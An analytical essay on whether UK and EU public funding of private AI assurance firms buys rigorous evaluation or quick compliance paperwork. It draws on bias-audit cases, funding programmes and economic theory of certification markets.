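# Public subsidy of private AI assurance startups: does it buy rigorous evaluation or fast compliance?

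## What AI assurance firms sell and why governments fund them

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. This definition, which follows the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), includes testing, auditing and certification. A company can do this work on its own systems or hire a third-party provider, a firm independent of the company that builds or deploys the system. These providers now form a young industry.

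Governments, chiefly in the UK and the EU, have begun to fund AI assurance firms. They hope for a growth industry and for AI systems that people have better reason to trust. The money could buy rigorous evaluation or fast compliance, meaning documents or certificates that sell mainly on speed and price and have little independent checking behind them. No published study appears to have measured whether firms' assessments become more rigorous after they receive subsidies, so any answer has to rely on related evidence.

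### An ordinary engagement

A company that wants to buy software to screen job applications, or the software's vendor, might hire an assurance firm to check whether the tool rejects one group of applicants more often than another. The law may also require an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public.

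The assurance firm and its client first agree on which system to assess, which faults to look for and which standard to apply. They then settle how much access the firm will get. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a range of access, from a system's inner workings to its documentation alone, and reports that providers often struggle to get what they need, partly because clients worry about confidential data. Limited access rules out many tests. For example, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor who wants to create test data must at least be able to query the system and see its outputs.

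Once the auditor of a hiring tool has the data, they usually apply the four-fifths rule, a benchmark from US employment guidelines. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 60 of every 100 white applicants and 45 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold and warrants scrutiny if the gap is also statistically significant. To find other faults, the auditor has to examine what drives the scores. In the UK government's worked example, an auditor finds that a sifting model favours candidates from a certain area, which matters because home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

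The firm also reads documents and talks to people. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of a whole engagement, with interview questions for everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, a grid for scoring the client's practices against good ones, and a template for the final report. The employer buys the final report and relies on it. Regulators and job applicants may rely on it too, but most of them will see only a summary and cannot repeat the work.

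### What the firms examine

Kim and colleagues adopt a distinction between technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of an AI system, and process audits, which examine how a company governs its systems. The main assurance products are one type or the other, or combine both.

| Product | What the firm or its software examines | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing | The system's outputs, sometimes its code or internals | Test results and a list of failures |
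| Bias audit | Outcomes by demographic group, or the client's own records of such tests | Ratios and an opinion, often for publication |
| Monitoring | The running system, again and again | Alerts when its behaviour changes |
| Governance software | Information about the client's systems and the rules that apply to them | Inventories, checklists, documents for regulators |
| Management-system certification | Policies, responsibilities and records | A certificate |

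Monitoring exists because evaluation results go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model or the software around it. Some products combine testing with paperwork. The assurance firm Eticas built software to automate compliance with the New York law. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) draws on that work to list weaknesses in the law, such as unreliable data and gaps in the demographic groups it covers.

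A product's name is a poor guide to whether an assurance firm tests a system itself or reviews the client's tests. HackerRank, which runs online assessments of job candidates, has a tool that scans webcam images for signs of cheating. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) explains that HackerRank ran the bias tests itself, on a public collection of face photographs, because it lacked suitable data from real candidates. BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed employees, observed some of the analysis and looked at samples of the test data. Every demographic group had the same selection rate, 1.000, and BABL AI gave a pass on all counts. It also called the test data limited in amount and quality, and stated that it had not certified the model as free of bias. This "bias audit" was largely a review of the client's own testing, and such audits are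 designed that way. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets out the criteria behind them, describes those criteria as the minimum an auditor needs to evaluate a good-faith analysis by the audited organisation.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes an audit that examined the system itself, though narrowly. Pymetrics is a startup that screens job applicants by having them play online games. In the summer of 2020, the team worked from the company's source code, documentation and representative datasets. They checked by hand that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, then fed it maliciously crafted data to try to trick it into approving a biased model. The attacks failed and pymetrics passed. The team did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job.

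Management-system certification is among the assurance services that rely most on paperwork. In June 2025 Workday (2025), which makes software for finance and human resources, announced that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. In a separate assessment, the firm Coalfire praised the company's clear documentation and evidence. A few weeks earlier, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, a US court had let a plaintiff notify other applicants aged 40 and over who said that Workday's screening had denied them recommendations. These allegations, even if true, would not contradict the certificate, because a company can have well-kept policies and a tool that disadvantages older applicants. Good process may well make bad outcomes rarer, but Kim and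 colleagues acknowledge that their framework takes this link as a widely accepted premise and does not test it.

### Certification, accreditation and the bill

Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation is confirmation, usually by a national body, that the assessor is competent and impartial. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits assessors. The word "certified" alone does not show whether the assessor is accredited.

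Often, no independent body has checked the competence of those who assess AI systems. The UK government found in 2025 that no accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Officials considered certifying individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, and accrediting whole firms. They chose to start with the professionals because they judged the market too immature for the other two. Even in a mature system, accreditation would show that an assessor was generally competent, but not that it had taken care in a particular assessment.

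Under a client-pays arrangement, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts may begin rubber-stamping. They also see pressure on firms that assess the most advanced models, because these firms depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

Contract terms can reduce an auditor's dependence on the client that pays it, to varying degrees. BABL AI stated that its fee had no bearing on its decision about HackerRank, which addresses the current contract but can't remove the hope of winning another. Pymetrics also paid for its audit, but under stronger protections: the money was a grant to Northeastern University, paid in full up front and not contingent on the result. The auditors kept their test plans to themselves and reserved the right to publish anything they found except proprietary material.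 Few commercial firms could stay in business on those terms. The contract, work plan and budget are public on the university's *Algorithm Audits* page.

### A measure of rigor

Judging whether subsidy buys rigor requires a definition of rigor that someone could, in principle, measure. A useful one is the probability that an assessment finds a serious fault that is present and reports it. The idea comes from accounting, where Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, credit DeAngelo (1981) with defining audit quality as the joint probability of discovering a breach and reporting it. They count this among the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, by DeFond and Zhang, emphasizes how much assurance an audit gives that the financial reporting is of high quality. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, still see little agreement on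 what audit quality means.

The attraction of DeAngelo's version is that it splits in two:

*rigor = detection × honest reporting*

Detection is the chance that the assessor finds a serious fault when there is one. Honest reporting is the chance that the assessor reports a serious fault it has found. Suppose, for illustration, that detection is 0.5 and honest reporting is 0.6. Out of 100 systems with a serious fault, the assessor finds 50 faults and reports 30, so rigor is 0.30. The assessor missed 50 of the 70 unreported faults and knew about the other 20.

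| | Detection | Honest reporting | Rigor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Better detection only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| More honest reporting only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

Rigor is detection multiplied by honest reporting, so improving one raises rigor more when the other is high. Raising detection by 0.2 adds 0.12 to rigor when honest reporting is 0.6 and 0.18 when it is 0.9. If honest reporting stays at 0.6, even a perfect testing tool cannot lift rigor above 0.6. A grant for better tools works directly on detection, but whether it also affects honest reporting is a separate question.

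The measure ignores false alarms, so an assessor who condemned every system would get a perfect score. It also depends on which faults are in scope, as later research on pymetrics shows. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, which looked acceptable. But US guidelines apply the rule job by job. When the researchers did the same, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions, which had drawn about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

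The 2020 auditors checked that the code tested each model for bias on a held-back set of past players. Their audit did not cover what later happened to real applicants for each position. An audit does not detect faults outside its scope, however honest the auditor, so none of this means that the 2020 auditors were careless or dishonest.

### Why governments pay

Industrial policy is the use of public money and rules to grow a chosen industry or keep it in the country. The notice for the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which is not specific to assurance, describes the aim as "growing and anchoring" important AI companies.

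Most support for assurance is supply-side subsidy, which is public money that goes to the assurance firms. It can be a grant, an equity investment in return for a share of the firm, free computing time, or a government contract. Blended finance combines a grant with a public equity investment in the same firm. Governments can also help in kind, as the UK does through its new Centre for AI Measurement. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reports that the centre has £10.5 million of government money, and the procurement notice for DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* lists helping industry to develop and validate assurance products among its tasks. A demand-side subsidy instead helps the assessed companies pay for assurance, for example with a voucher. If the client still picks the assessor, the voucher money goes to whichever firms clients already prefer, whatever their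 reasons.

Governments fund AI assurance both to promote trustworthy AI and to grow the assurance sector. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) entry describes the vision behind that £11 million fund as a "credible and scalable" market, where "credible" refers to trustworthy AI and "scalable" to the growth of a sector that British ministers have called "an economic activity in its own right". In the official reasoning, the aims support each other because good assurance gives buyers confidence, confident buyers adopt more AI, and the economy grows. There is a fair case for spending public money this way. The UK government argues that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak, and if the bottleneck is a lack of good tests, paying for better ones should catch more problems.

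Still, a government can achieve growth without rigor. Officials can count revenue, jobs and investment every year, but they usually can't see rigor, because a report that missed a fault looks just like a report on a system that had none. The roadmap that promises growth also acknowledges that the quality of the goods and services on sale is "currently unclear".

Suppose one AI system in five has a serious fault and assessors raise no false alarms. At a rigor of 0.30, about 15% of the systems with a clean report are faulty, not much better than the 20% a reader would assume without a report. At 0.63, the figure is about 8%. If the industry triples its sales from 100 assessments to 300 while rigor stays at 0.30, that is a clear success by the first aim. The number of faults reported rises from 6 to 18, but the number of faulty systems with a clean report also rises, from 14 to 42. Whether the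 public is better off depends on what the 200 new clients would have done otherwise. If they would have used their systems unchecked, the assessments have revealed 12 more faults. If they would have waited until someone could vouch for the systems, the clean reports have helped put 28 more faulty ones into use.

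## What governments have funded and who received the money

In the UK, a public laboratory holds a £10.5 million contract for AI measurement. The only private companies there known to have won a government grant for assurance work shared £100,000. In the EU, the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds young technology companies, has backed assurance startups directly and offered one up to €7.5 million.

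Press releases about these awards tend to mix money that a government has set aside, money it owes under a contract and money that a company will get only if certain conditions are met. The ledger below therefore lists each programme's budget separately from its recipients. Sovereign AI, which appears three times, is the UK government's venture fund for AI startups of all kinds, so most of its budget is unrelated to assurance.

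| Programme | Money | Assurance recipients | What the published terms or plans ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK) | Over £465,000 in grants | Four projects, one of them led by private companies (£100,000) | New ways to address bias, with real-world examples |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund (UK) | £11 million | No firm named so far | New assurance methods for highly capable AI |
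| Centre for AI Measurement (UK) | £10.5 million contract, apparently from the fund above | National Physical Laboratory | Minimum numbers of research outputs, projects and events |
| Sovereign AI investments and computing time (UK) | Over £600 million for all kinds of AI | None among 14 named companies | For computing time: strategic relevance, room to grow, technical quality, need |
| Sovereign AI Strategic Assets grants (UK) | £9 million in the first round | Open to assurance projects | Scores for feasibility, impact, governance and cost |
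| Sovereign AI procurement (UK) | Up to £100 million in contracts | Open to assurance firms | In one of four challenges, an evidence-based way to manage the risks of AI agents |
| EIC Accelerator (EU) | Grant plus equity | Giskard | Improve and validate its testing software |
| EIC Accelerator (EU) | €2.5 million grant, €5 million in reserved equity | Deeploy | Extend its tools for explaining AI decisions and for compliance |

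None of these terms appears to tie payment to an independent check of how many serious faults a product finds. Funders could ask for one, such as a seeded-fault test, in which a tester plants known faults in a system and counts how many the product or auditor catches.

### Four projects on bias

The Fairness Innovation Challenge is the only UK programme in the ledger that has finished. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, opened it in October 2023. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) listed up to £400,000 in funding and asked for solutions that focused on real-world examples. Britain's data protection and equality regulators agreed to guide the winners. The grants eventually totalled more than £465,000, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), and the projects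 finished in March 2025.

The Open University, one of the winners, reported 75 submissions for four awards. King's College London and the Alan Turing Institute led two of the other projects. The last award, worth £100,000, went to two companies, Coefficient and Bays Consulting, which had met through a supplier network run by the government unit ACE (2024). Private companies therefore received about a fifth of the money, and the rest went to projects led by universities and a research institute.

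The Open University's grant went to the team that had built its Early Alert Indicators dashboard, which about 2,000 of the university's staff use. The team set out to tackle bias in systems of this kind, so the project was a developer improving its own work rather than third-party assurance. That may well be a sensible use of public money, since the people who built a system know it best and already have the data. But it tells us little about whether an outside firm would find a fault and report it to a client who would rather not hear about it.

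One planned output was a framework for the responsible use of AI in analysing students' learning. In late 2025, more than six months after the projects had ended, the Open University team was still preparing the final version. DSIT's own findings, published in December 2025, begin with the obstacles organisations face in dealing with bias, such as getting the demographic data that a bias test needs. Future applicants can use these lessons, but showing that a new method makes assessments more rigorous would require testing it on systems with known biases and counting how many it caught and how many it missed.

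### An £11 million fund and no round for firms

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund was meant to be much larger, at £11 million. When the UK government announced it in September 2025, ministers said it would fund new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI systems, with the first round opening for applications in spring 2026. They also considered using it to test assurance products alongside new AI systems in the country's AI Adoption Hubs. According to the OECD, the money can support research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods.

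No round for firms appears to have opened that spring or since. The OECD updated its entry on the fund in late July 2026 and still wrote that it "will issue" the £11 million. In September the trade association techUK held a meeting to review the government's plans for assurance. techUK's *One year on* (2026) listed on the agenda what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that a round was close but its priorities were still open to discussion. In November the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) held a launch event for its new Centre for AI Measurement. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promised guests information about "future funding and support opportunities".

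A member of the House of Lords asked the government what it was doing to support startups in AI safety and governance, and innovation in AI assurance. In an answer dated 3 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), the minister cited Sovereign AI, NPL's new centre and a scheme that will let companies deploy AI products under close supervision. The minister did not mention the £11 million fund or a funding round for firms.

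Most of the fund's money seems to have gone to the centre. DSIT signed a contract with NPL on 21 January 2026 worth £10.5 million before VAT. A week later, NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said that it would deliver the fund's objectives. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reported that the centre's creation "forms part of" the £11 million, and Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) also described the centre as part of the fund. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* describes NPL and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, as anchoring the innovation work of the government's plan through the centre.

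There is weak evidence that the two sums are separate. In an answer of 10 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan listed the fund and the centre as separate steps. But a minister could easily list them that way even if the centre were the largest thing the fund pays for.

If the centre's contract comes wholly out of the fund, £0.5 million is left for everyone else, about the size of the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If the sums are separate, the government has set aside £21.5 million in total. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the entire fund, so either DSIT accounts for the tax elsewhere or part of the money comes from another budget. The centre may also pass some of its money on to firms, which would explain why future funding was mentioned at its launch. A published budget for the fund would answer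 these questions.

Even the full £11 million would be small relative to the UK's AI assurance market, which the government estimates generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024, from more than 520 companies. Split evenly, the fund would give each company around £21,000, less than an engineer's yearly salary. A grant of a few hundred thousand pounds can decide whether a young firm builds a product at all, but a fund of this size cannot do much to change what the market as a whole rewards.

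### What the Centre for AI Measurement does

NPL is the UK's national institute for measurement science. For AI, this involves defining exactly what a test measures, estimating how uncertain the result is, and making results repeatable and comparable. Crick explains that buyers need this work because a test may show how a system performed on one dataset, but they also have to know the conditions of the test and how far the result applies to an organisation with different data, routines and human oversight.

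There is a good case for giving this work to a public laboratory. A startup that develops a better test has a commercial reason to keep it secret, whereas a laboratory can publish the method for every assessor to use. techUK says that without common benchmarks and metrics, it is hard to verify different providers' claims or compare them. Shared methods would mainly improve detection. They could also help a little with honest reporting, because leaving out a bad result is riskier for a firm that knows others can repeat its test.

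Under DSIT's contract, NPL is to set up a centre that speeds up the creation of new testing tools, run a research programme on good practice and measures of performance, help companies develop and validate assurance products, and coordinate knowledge sharing. Validation matters most for rigor, since it would let NPL find out whether an assurance product does what its vendor promises. NPL also hopes to bring trustworthy tools "to market faster". If a shortage of agreed test methods is holding good products back, a laboratory that supplies those methods can help with both speed and rigor.

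The performance indicators in the contract notice measure activity, so they do not show whether this is happening or whether anyone's assessments have improved. Each year, NPL must deliver at least three research outputs and three events or other external engagements. Over the programme, it must also take part in at least three joint research projects or industry events, and hold a similar number of training or outreach events for schools, small companies or communities. NPL could meet all these targets without validating any products. However, the targets are minimums, and a national laboratory with a four-year contract will probably do much more.

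DSIT awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative. Private laboratories therefore could not bid.

It is too early to judge the results. The contract began on 1 April 2026 and runs until the end of March 2030. Five months in, NPL was still asking assurance providers, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators what they could not yet test, what stood in the way and where public support would add value. Its call for evidence closed on 9 October, and the answers will help decide which testing problems the centre takes on first. The questions covered methods, measures, tools and infrastructure, and largely left out governance matters such as who should pay assessors or check on them.

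### A venture fund with assurance on its list

Sovereign AI has far more money than either of these programmes. It launched in April 2026 as a £500 million fund. The Chancellor added £140 million in the autumn Budget, and Sovereign AI now gives its size as more than £600 million. It makes early investments of £1 million to £10 million on market terms, and can add free time on public supercomputers, fast visas for foreign recruits, grants and government contracts. "Trust, Safety & Assurance" is one of its six priority sectors. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) named AI governance and safety as a focus as early as May.

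Announcements and press reports between April and November 2026 name at least fourteen companies that received equity or computing time from the UK's Sovereign AI fund, and none of them is mainly an AI assurance firm. 150sec listed the first seven. Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure, received equity, while Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive, Odyssey and Twig received computing time. In May the fund invested in Ineffable Intelligence, which develops learning algorithms, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs medicines, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). In July it invested in the chip designer OLIX. The UK government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing the chips* lists OLIX as the fifth company to receive equity.

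The later awards follow the same pattern. In October the fund invested in Augur and gave it access to the country's most powerful supercomputer. Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026) describes Augur as a security company, which is a different business from testing AI systems for clients. In November the fund backed Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026), and the chip company Fractile (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

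Agon, a defence company that the fund also backed in November, comes closest to assurance. It is building a simulated battlefield where developers can train military AI and test, for example, whether a tool still works after an enemy has disrupted its communications. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) puts the whole funding round at $70 million, from private investors and two public funds, at a valuation of $450 million. The simulator could well expose serious faults that would otherwise appear only in combat. But Agon is better described as a supplier of development tools than as an independent assessor, because it also wants to help train the systems that use the simulator, and one of its founders speaks of building AI models as well.

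According to 150sec, the fund intends to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies. It has named only a fraction of them, so it may still invest in assurance firms. If it does, the government will become part-owner of a company whose value depends on its sales. When a member of Parliament asked in May 2026 how the government would judge the fund's success, Narayan replied that officials would evaluate it against its strategic objectives (Parallel Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund*, 2026). The fund describes its mission as helping founders to start and grow in Britain and to win abroad. By that standard, an assurance firm with fast-growing revenue is a success whether its customers want careful testing or quick paperwork.

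### Computing time, grants and government contracts

Sovereign AI can also support assurance firms without buying shares in them. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* describes three ways to do so, each with different requirements for applicants.

The first is computing time. In a round that has now closed, a startup could apply for up to a million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that run AI models). Trust and assurance was among the focus areas. Computing time suits firms that test large models, because they may have to run the same system thousands of times to find a rare failure. Assessors looked at an applicant's relevance to national capability, its path to growth, its technical quality and ambition, and its need for computing power.

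Grants for "strategic assets" had stricter terms. The UK government offered £9 million in a first round, in awards ranging from £1 million to the full amount. Assurance was among the eligible fields, but the money could pay only for valuable datasets or automated laboratories, so an assurance firm would have needed to propose something like a large collection of test cases. Applicants had to score at least four out of five on each of technical feasibility, impact, governance, and cost.

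The government covered a larger share of costs for projects whose results competitors could also use. It could cover all eligible costs if a project gave everyone open access and its creator would not profit from it. A commercial project could normally get half, or up to 70% if it offered broad access to others and would not go ahead without the funding. Applying such a rule to test data could improve detection at many firms, but publishing test cases also lets developers prepare for them. The first round closed in June 2026, and the government hopes to follow it with a programme of up to £160 million.

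Procurement differs again because the government buys something it wants to use. Up to £100 million is available for contracts with startups and other small companies. One of the first four challenges concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Bidders can offer a way for heads of information security to judge the risks of a particular agent in a particular setting. They can also offer a way to reduce those risks through the agent's design, monitoring or controls. Under the specification, the approach should be based on evidence and, ideally, run automatically.

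A government department that relies on such a tool has its own reason to care whether it works, because the department suffers the consequences if the tool misses a dangerous agent. By contrast, a clean report may be all that an employer needs when it buys a bias audit because the law requires one. The challenge also puts some weight on speed, asking bidders to support the adoption of agents "at pace". Suppliers keep their intellectual property and may sell the product elsewhere, so a tool made for a demanding public customer could later reach private customers.

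Innovate UK's smaller scheme, *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, funds benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers and assessors test AI models. It invited projects with total costs of £500,000 to £750,000, which had to start by September 2026 and last six to twelve months. A single project may cost more than the whole Fairness Innovation Challenge did. Assessors need benchmarks to find faults in models, but a benchmark is not an assurance service, and developers can just as easily use one to advertise their models.

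### The European awards

The EIC funds companies directly. Its Accelerator programme offers blended finance, which at least two companies that sell AI assurance software have won.

Giskard, a French company, makes software that automatically tests AI models. In the project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the company argued that existing tools rely too much on manual work and leave engineers unable to keep up. It promised to improve and validate its software and extend it to images and time-series data. It also aimed to become Europe's leading supplier of software that helps organisations prepare for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

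An engineer who wants to know why a model fails will value a tool that finds more failures. A company preparing for the AI Act may value that too, but it also needs something to show a regulator, and a tool that finds fewer failures may be more convenient for that purpose. It is unclear from the project summary which kind of customer would shape the product. The word "validate" is encouraging, but a company can validate software in many ways, and checking that it runs reliably for customers is easier than measuring how many faults it misses.

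Deeploy, from Utrecht, announced up to €7.5 million from the EIC. Silicon Canals reported that €2.5 million of this is a grant and that the EIC has reserved the remaining €5 million as equity for Deeploy's next funding round, so the company did not yet have two-thirds of the announced total. If that round depends on private investors, as such rounds usually do, Deeploy will have to persuade them that its product sells in order to receive the equity.

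Deeploy's software explains how AI models reach their decisions, looks for risks and bias, and automatically writes compliance documents for the AI Act. The same grant can therefore pay for both better detection and faster paperwork. Tim Kleinloog, the company's chief technology officer, said the money would take AI governance beyond "check-the-box compliance". The company's plans include better explanations of complex models and more features for complying with EU law and international standards.

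Software connected to a running model may describe it more accurately than a consultant who has interviewed its developers, so it would be unfair to treat automated documents as a sign of fast compliance. But a complete set of documents is not evidence that someone has looked for faults. Giskard and Deeploy both sell tools that a company can use on its own AI systems, so even if the tools find more faults, the company may be left to decide what to report.

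Outside the EU's programmes, Switzerland's national innovation agency, Innosuisse, has made an award to LatticeFlow AI, a Zurich company whose software evaluates AI models.

The EU and its member states also share the cost of testing and experimentation facilities, where developers can try AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. The money goes to the organisations that run the facilities, and startups that use them get help with testing, an arrangement that resembles a demand-side subsidy.

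The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, has also set out to buy help with safety evaluation. Like a grant, such a contract can fund a private firm, but the regulator chooses and pays the evaluator, so the developer under evaluation cannot switch to another one after a bad result.

### How much reached private firms

The UK has so far awarded about £10.97 million specifically for AI assurance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the Centre for AI Measurement. NPL, a public laboratory, holds a contract for about 96% of this. The private firms Coefficient and Bays Consulting received £100,000, just under 1%, and the rest went to projects led by the universities and the Turing Institute.

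That could change quickly. Sovereign AI's smallest normal investment is £1 million, so a single deal of that size with an assurance firm would be worth ten times all the grant money that private companies are known to have received. A first round of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund could have a similar effect, even with only £0.5 million to spend. Some of NPL's work will also benefit firms in kind, through validation, shared methods and advice, but there is no published estimate of its value.

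In the EU, the balance between startups and public bodies is harder to state because the testing facilities serve many purposes besides assurance. But the individual awards are much larger. Deeploy's grant is around twenty times the one Coefficient and Bays Consulting shared.

These numbers limit what anyone can learn from the programmes. A comparison of subsidised and unsubsidised British assurance firms would include only two subsidised firms, which worked on a single project. The EIC's portfolio offers more to study, but an award alone does not show what the money changed. Giskard's project summary states that EIC support was "crucially needed". This may be true, but every applicant has a reason to write it. Testing it would require comparing Giskard with similar companies that narrowly missed out on EIC funding.

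## What economic theory predicts

Giskard's statement that it "crucially needed" public support may well be true of young assurance firms in general. Economic theory gives good reasons why private money alone would pay for too little careful testing. It also gives reasons why a subsidised industry could grow without its reports becoming more reliable. Which reasons apply depends largely on whether clients want their assessors to find faults.

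### The case for subsidy

A firm that works out how to catch a new kind of fault pays for the experts, the failed attempts and the validation. Rivals can then copy the method, and regulators and the public benefit without paying. Esposito and Zhang (2026) formalise this argument for AI benchmarks in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They assume that a private producer captures only a fraction α of the value that a better benchmark has for society. The producer stops investing when its share of the extra value no longer covers the extra cost, which is sooner than is best for society. If α were 0.2, for instance, a firm would spend £100,000 on an improvement only if it was worth at least £500,000 to society. An improvement worth £400,000 would not be made, although it is worth four times its cost.

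Tests also become less useful over time. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question distinguishes between the best AI models only while its difficulty is close to what those models can do, and it loses value once developers have trained on it. Someone has to keep writing harder questions, at a cost that rises faster and faster because few experts can write them. The shortfall in investment therefore returns with each generation of AI models.

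When a firm's work benefits others who don't pay for it, economists call the benefit an externality. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, list externalities among three standard justifications for supporting an industry. Even failures can create them. Many of the first French mills to mechanise cotton spinning got the layout of the factory floor wrong, and later mills learned from their mistakes. An assurance startup whose method fails may also have been worth funding, as long as others find out what went wrong.

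Another justification for subsidy is coordination failure, where each of two investments would pay off only if the other went ahead. Investors hesitate to fund auditors until the law requires audits, which lawmakers hesitate to do while nobody can carry them out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. If every leading developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit, the existing organisations could not meet the demand at once. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to undergo independent evaluation, but only if they can find qualified assessors. A shortage of assessors can therefore suspend the demand that would have drawn more of them into the market. Funding assessors early is one way to prevent this.

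The remaining justification is that industries need public inputs, such as specialised training or infrastructure, which a government has to direct to one use or another. The shared measurement methods that NPL is supposed to develop are a good example.

The case for subsidy also draws on the difficulty of judging quality. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats third-party audits as a way to reduce information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows about its product and what outsiders know. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "credence good" for AI capabilities that buyers cannot assess directly and know only through test scores. But the term also fits audits themselves, since a client who receives a clean report can rarely tell whether the auditor was thorough.

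Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this kind of ignorance can destroy a market. In his example, used cars are worth between 0 and 2 to their owners, spread evenly, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers. With full information, many cars would sell. But buyers see only the price. At any price *p*, only owners who value their car at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody will pay *p*. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold.

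The same could happen to audits. Suppose that a careful audit costs the vendor £30,000 and is worth £50,000 to the client, while a quick one costs £5,000 and is worth £8,000. A client who cannot tell them apart, and who expects half of all audits to be careful, will pay at most £29,000. Careful vendors lose money at that price and leave the market. Clients eventually notice that only quick audits remain, and the price drops to £8,000 or less. A subsidy of £5,000 per careful audit would have kept the careful vendors in business.

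Akerlof found the same problem in lending. In India, large city banks had prime rates of 6% to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15% to 50%. An outsider who tried to profit from the difference would have attracted the worst borrowers. The moneylender could charge so much because he knew his clients personally or could make them repay. A startup with few assets and an unfamiliar testing method is hard for a lender to judge, so it may struggle to borrow even if the method is excellent. A grant would let it show that the method works.

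### The case against subsidy

The government can pay £5,000 per careful audit only if it can recognise one. If it can't, it has to pay careful and quick vendors alike. At a price of £29,000, a vendor then earns £4,000 from a careful audit and £29,000 from a quick one. Without the subsidy, the vendor would lose £1,000 on the careful audit and earn £24,000 on the quick one. The quick audit is £25,000 more profitable in both cases, so the subsidy keeps careful vendors solvent but gives nobody a reason to be careful. This matters more for audits than for used cars, because an auditor decides how much care to take with each client. The remedies that Akerlof discusses, such as guarantees, brand names and licensing, instead make poor quality easier to see or more expensive for the seller.

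Akerlof's buyers want good cars, but a company that needs an audit to satisfy a regulator or a customer may prefer a lenient auditor and may know where to find one. If so, competition among vendors could reduce rigor.

Theorists disagree about what competition does to certifiers. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard, and that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. By this reasoning, a government that helps new assurance firms enter the market also helps the people who read their reports. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that even a single certifier gives sellers more reason to offer high quality, though less than they would have if buyers knew everything.

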